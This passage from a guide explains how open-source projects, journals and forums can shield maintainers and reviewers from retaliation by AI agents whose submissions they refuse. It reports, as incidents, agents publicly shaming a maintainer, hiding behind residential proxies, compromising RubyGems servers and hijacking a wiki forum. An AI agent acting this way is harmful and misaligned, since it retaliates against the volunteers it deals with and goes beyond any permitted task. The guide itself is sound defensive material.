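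This tends to happen to the most committed member. Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, although curl has a team of seven, and that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. He has been open about this and is already widely associated with curl, but on an anonymous panel the same pattern would also weaken anonymity. Outsiders who noticed that refusals stopped whenever one maintainer went on holiday could work out who was making them, and a notice stating that three maintainers took part might no longer be true.

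One simple fix is to rotate the quick check every week. Another is to have the draw skip anyone who has already done a full share that month. If too few members are then available, the project should openly use a smaller panel instead of letting one person vote on everything.

The reviewers should also agree, before a flood arrives, on what they will cut first. They might decide to hear only appeals if the panel's median wait exceeds three weeks, and to close the project to new submissions for two weeks if the backlog still grows for another month. The project account can then announce each step as a rule taking effect, so no individual reviewer has to propose the closure and risk being blamed for it by disappointed contributors.

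## Choosing protections for a given project, journal or forum

Committees, rotas and anonymity protect a gatekeeper only if several people could have made the decision. Conferences and large projects usually have enough people for that, but a project with one maintainer doesn't. The table gives a workable combination of these protections for four kinds of gate.

| Gate | Setup | Who stays visible | Time | Cost to accountability | Likeliest failure |
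|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maintainer | A rule that a script can apply, a cap on submissions, and a helper who has agreed to step in | The maintainer | A few hours to set up | Nobody checks the maintainer's decisions unless the helper hears appeals | An attacker blames the maintainer anyway |
| Large software project | A rotating quick check, random panels of three for hard cases, and refusals from a project account | The contributor contact and the list of maintainers | About 20 hours a week for 300 submissions | Contributors can't see who decided, so the project needs sealed records and audits | One member does most of the work, or comments from a personal account before the vote |
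| Journal or conference | An unpublished list of reviewers, a new label for each paper, and decisions signed "the editors" | The chief editor or the conference chairs | Little more than ordinary peer review | Authors can't spot a rival among the reviewers | The platform leaks names, or a review's text gives its writer away |
| Forum or wiki | Lasting pseudonyms, removal notices from a team account, and a second moderator for appeals | The moderators' pseudonyms | A few minutes for each disputed case | Members can check a pseudonym's record but not the person's interests | Somebody connects a pseudonym to a legal name |

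### A project with one maintainer

A project account can't hide a sole maintainer, because everybody knows who runs it. Writing "we" in refusals makes things worse, because an agent that reads the project's history can show that there is no "we" and add this true accusation to any invented ones. A sole maintainer can personally refuse fewer submissions, leave less material for an attacker to use, and arrange help in advance.

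A good way to refuse less is to accept problems before accepting code. The maintainer marks an issue as accepted, and a script closes any pull request that doesn't link to an accepted issue. An invented closing text:

> This project has one maintainer, who reviews a change only after accepting the problem it solves. This pull request doesn't link to an accepted problem, so a script closed it. Nobody has judged the code or its author. Instructions for proposing a problem are in the contribution policy.

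The script doesn't need to guess whether AI wrote the code. If the maintainer never accepts a problem, the issue stays open, so there may be no refusal for an agent to attack. The drawbacks are that honest newcomers have to wait, sometimes without ever getting an answer, and that agents can flood the issue tracker instead.

Turning pull requests off is more drastic because it also hides all existing ones, including the public list of past refusals, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Limiting pull requests to collaborators leaves the old ones visible. A maintainer who wants to hide only some of them can archive them, individually or in bulk. GitHub announced that feature in May and released it on 16 July, according to *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026). None of these measures recalls notification emails that GitHub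 has already sent.

A small project can lose a lot of useful work by closing to outside contributors. Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building web pages, has two active core members. In Déramond (2026), *Triaging open source with agents*, one of them counts 216 pull requests from about 130 outside contributors in twelve months. The project merged 60 and closed 106 without merging. Even if agents had sent all 106, and 1 in 10,000 such closures led to retaliation, the chance of an attack in the year would be about 1%. Giving up 60 useful changes to avoid that makes little sense, unless an attack would put the maintainer's job or safety at risk.

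Bootstrap's maintainers have also built a tool that uses AI agents to analyse every open issue and pull request and draft a reply. The two maintainers still make every decision and post every response. The number of open items has fallen from over 500 to 230 in a few months, though other work may have contributed. A sole maintainer could copy the tool to save time, but it wouldn't protect them from retaliation, because a person's name still appears on each reply.

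Someone starting a new project can use a pseudonym from the first day. GitHub's terms of April 2026 require a valid email address but not a real name. Switching to a pseudonym later helps much less, because the code's change history keeps the old name and other people have copies of that history.

Sole maintainers of different projects can also form a group to share refusals. Suppose four maintainers each have about 30 agent submissions a year to refuse. A private draw assigns each case to one of the four, who applies the project's written rule, and a bot posts the result. Each maintainer still handles about 30 cases a year, but makes only about a quarter of the refusals for their own project. Each project's policy should describe the arrangement, since outsiders will otherwise assume that the project's owner decided.

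This pool doesn't require anyone to trust strangers with the code. If an organisation account owns the project on GitHub, the owner can give helpers the "triage" role, which lets them label and close pull requests but not merge them. A helper with bad intentions, like the contributor behind the xz backdoor, could then refuse good work but not add malicious code. The pool's weakness is that an angry agent may still blame the project's owner despite any explanation in the policy, just as players in the committee experiments blamed the proposer.

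Chiang argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) that outsiders should help review changes and reproduce bugs, and that projects should recognise this work as a contribution. This would suit newcomers whose code is no longer scarce, although projects would need time to learn whose reviews are reliable.

The last step is to choose someone who can help if an attack comes. A past contributor is a good choice because previous contributors, like owners and collaborators, can report pull requests and comments, according to GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam*, so the target doesn't have to. A maintainer with nobody to ask could try GitHub's vetted Maintainer Community, where Mitchell says project owners share advice.

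### Shared homes and outside help

Joining a group that maintains many projects gives a sole maintainer colleagues, but the best-known group of this kind, Jazzband, is closing. For ten years it gave everyone who joined the right to change the code of its Python projects. It grew to 3,135 members and maintained 84 projects. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, said in March that a flood of AI-generated submissions had made this open access unsafe (Jazzband, 2026). Even before that, the group had come to depend on Leidel alone, because every project transfer and change of permissions went through him.

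Jazzband's *Wind-Down Plan* (2026) schedules project transfers until the end of December and the archiving of any remaining projects for early 2027. Leidel recommends Django Commons, a group for projects built on the web framework Django, which had five administrators and 15 active projects in March. Willison (2024) quotes the group's founder, Tim Schilling, as wanting several administrators from the start, partly so that one person's departure would do less damage. Leidel knew of no equivalent for Python projects unrelated to Django.

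Foundations and companies have put most of their 2026 money and staff into security reports:

- In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".
- In June it launched Akrites, a shared team that fixes and discloses vulnerabilities in critical software. Its backers include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Linux Foundation (2026) lists them).
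- Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) credits it with more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects.
- A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects, or about 16 each, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

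These programmes could spare a maintainer many refusals, because somebody else discards the false reports. But they concentrate on widely used software and cover security findings, whereas the matplotlib dispute was over an ordinary code change. Some maintainers also distrust them. In August a participant on a security mailing list claimed that Akrites would take over any project that fixed its software too slowly. Someone pointed out in reply that Akrites promises to work on maintainers' terms and to step in only where a critical package has no active maintainer (Openwall, 2026). A sole maintainer who takes a break after an attack should still announce a return date, so that nobody mistakes the break for abandonment.

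### Gates with several gatekeepers

Large projects have enough people for panels and anonymous review, but those people are short of time. Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-value AI work. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that the problem is worst in large projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Large projects therefore have the most reason to reserve panels for hard cases.

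The organisation as a whole should set limits on submissions, so that no individual maintainer has to choose the limit for one repository and take the blame for it. Since August, a GitHub organisation has been able to set one pull request limit for all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

People also need a way to report an attacker's conduct. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a committee that handles conduct complaints, and members step aside from any report that involves them. People who don't trust the committee can write to senior staff at NumFOCUS, the nonprofit that supports the project. A large project can copy this, but the committee's members will be visible too, so none of them should decide on submissions.

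Journals and conferences already hide reviewers from authors, so most of the extra work is protecting the list of reviewers' identities and preparing for a leak. The editor who signs the rejection is still exposed. Signing the letter "the editors" helps if the journal has several, and an author who suspects a conflict of interest can go to an ombudsman. Journals have an advantage over software projects because they can require a corresponding author with a verified identity, so an operator has to give a name before submitting.

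On a forum or wiki, moderators who use lasting pseudonyms should also send removal notices from a team account where the software allows it, and think carefully before speaking to the press under a legal name. Strict rules save moderators work but can exclude the wrong people. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum, banned AI projects in October, their new rules also kept out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English. Those maintainers lost one of the places where they could look for helpers.

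### Acting against the agent and its operator

The rival approach keeps gatekeepers named and holds whoever runs the agent responsible. If this worked, it would be better than anonymity, because volunteers would keep public credit for their work, contributors would know who had judged them, and operators would have a reason to supervise their agents. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, argues that such abuse is preventable and that AI platforms need better safeguards. The approach has four parts, and each has achieved something so far.

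Traceability means that somebody can find the person behind an agent. GitHub's terms make a human responsible for every account, but that human needs to supply only an email address. In the Matplotlib case, the agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh kept the clues he had found about the operator's location to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. On Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist named its operator unprompted, but editors couldn't tell at the time whether the name was right. The Wikipedian notes that a second suspected agent there used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary homes. Tracing an internet address then leads to an uninvolved household.

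Even agents run by a famous company can take months to trace. AI agents attacked RubyGems in May, but an outside report linked them to OpenAI only in September (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers*, 2026). MacDonald (2026) writes in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that Reuters also revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed.

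Liability means making the operator pay for the harm. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, points out that an agent has no legal personhood and so can't be held to account itself. GitHub's terms make the account's owner responsible, but that is a promise to GitHub and doesn't by itself give the victim a claim. The victim would have to sue for defamation or something similar, and neither of the two detailed cases has led to a known judgment against an operator.

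Liability also deters only people who expect to be identified. Suppose an attack does $50,000 of harm and the operator has a 2% chance of being identified. Full compensation would cost the operator $1,000 on average, and a careless operator may not think about it. A company with assets and a reputation is much more likely to be identified, so liability should deter it more.

Platforms can act without knowing who the operator is. GitHub's acceptable use policies forbid defamatory content and abuse of individuals. The matplotlib agent and TomWikiAssist both published their posts on GitHub's web hosting, so GitHub could have removed both, and a single report might have taken down the attack on Shambaugh. But he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account because deleting it would have destroyed the public record. A target should therefore save copies before reporting anything, and ask the platform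 to hide the material without deleting it.

Removing accounts works less well against an operator who persists. In *Running tasks in the cursor cloud can result in GitHub being banned*, posted on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that GitHub had blocked four of their accounts, each newly created and connected to cloud agents. The user denied breaking any rules. The case shows that GitHub's filters catch automated newcomers, but the same person can return several times, and the filters may block harmless users. An agent can also publish on another host. Shambaugh stresses that nobody can shut these agents down centrally, because many run on personal computers with free software and openly available models.

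GitHub's newer controls limit submissions but do not identify AI agents. In February a developer asked GitHub to detect pull requests from agents so that projects could block only those. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) found no reply from GitHub staff. By the summer GitHub was still only exploring ways to catch accounts that send pull requests to hundreds of projects at once (GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*).

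Public support was the protection that worked fastest for Shambaugh. Larson and Willison (2026) both wrote about the attack the next day, 12 February. Larson explained that the maintainer had closed the pull request under the project's own policy, which mattered because some people had seen only the agent's version. Supporters don't need to find the agent's operator, but they do need to notice the attack. Matplotlib is famous, and a volunteer on an obscure library may get no such help. That volunteer could at least leave a record by reporting the attack to the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone.

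An anonymous operator can defeat the first two parts completely and the third by moving elsewhere. Gatekeepers should still report attacks and support one another, because both take little effort. But they can't rely on reaching the source of an attack, so anyone an attack would especially harm needs protection in advance.

### Testing the setup with ten past refusals

A project that hides who makes its decisions should check whether outsiders can find out. Once its reviewers have agreed to the test, the project picks ten refusals at random from the past six months and asks three trusted people from outside the project to name who made each one. The testers work separately, use only public records, and stop once they have named an account or written "don't know". They also write down the clue behind each answer. At ten minutes per refusal, the test takes the three testers five hours between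 them.

The project has to set the failing score before it sees any answers, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. If each refusal came from one of ten equally likely reviewers, a tester who guesses on ten refusals will get one right on average and has only a 1.3% chance of getting four or more. Four or more correct answers from any tester should therefore require a change. If a panel of three decided each case and naming any member counts as correct, a guesser will get three right on average, and seven is a sensible failing score.

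Passing is weaker evidence than failing. If outsiders can really identify the reviewer in 30% of cases, a single tester has only about a 35% chance of reaching four. Even a score of zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 26%. For this reason the project should also fix any clue that led to two correct answers, whatever the total. An invented result:

> Tester B correctly identified the reviewer in five of ten refusals, above our limit of three. In four of those five, the reviewer had asked the contributor a question before the vote. In the fifth, the reviewer had written the linked issue. From Monday, all questions will come from the project account, and nobody will decide on a change that addresses an issue they wrote. We will test ten newer refusals in March.

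One tester should use a current AI model, since an attacker could do the same. The best model has identified more than half of a conference's reviewers from their text alone. If the project has archived its refusals, the testers should also see the messages that contributors received, because archiving a refusal doesn't hide it from someone who already has the email.

When a project has only one maintainer, everyone knows who rejected each submission, so the testers should instead explain why it failed. If more than two of the ten explanations cite the maintainer's opinion rather than the rule, the closing text needs rewriting. On a forum, the testers try to find the legal name behind each moderator's pseudonym, with the moderators' consent. The forum fails if they identify even one, because that exposes everything the moderator has done. A journal can't show confidential reviews to outsiders,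 but it can use editorial board members who had no part in the cases as testers. Any gate should repeat the test when its group of reviewers shrinks or a much stronger model comes out.
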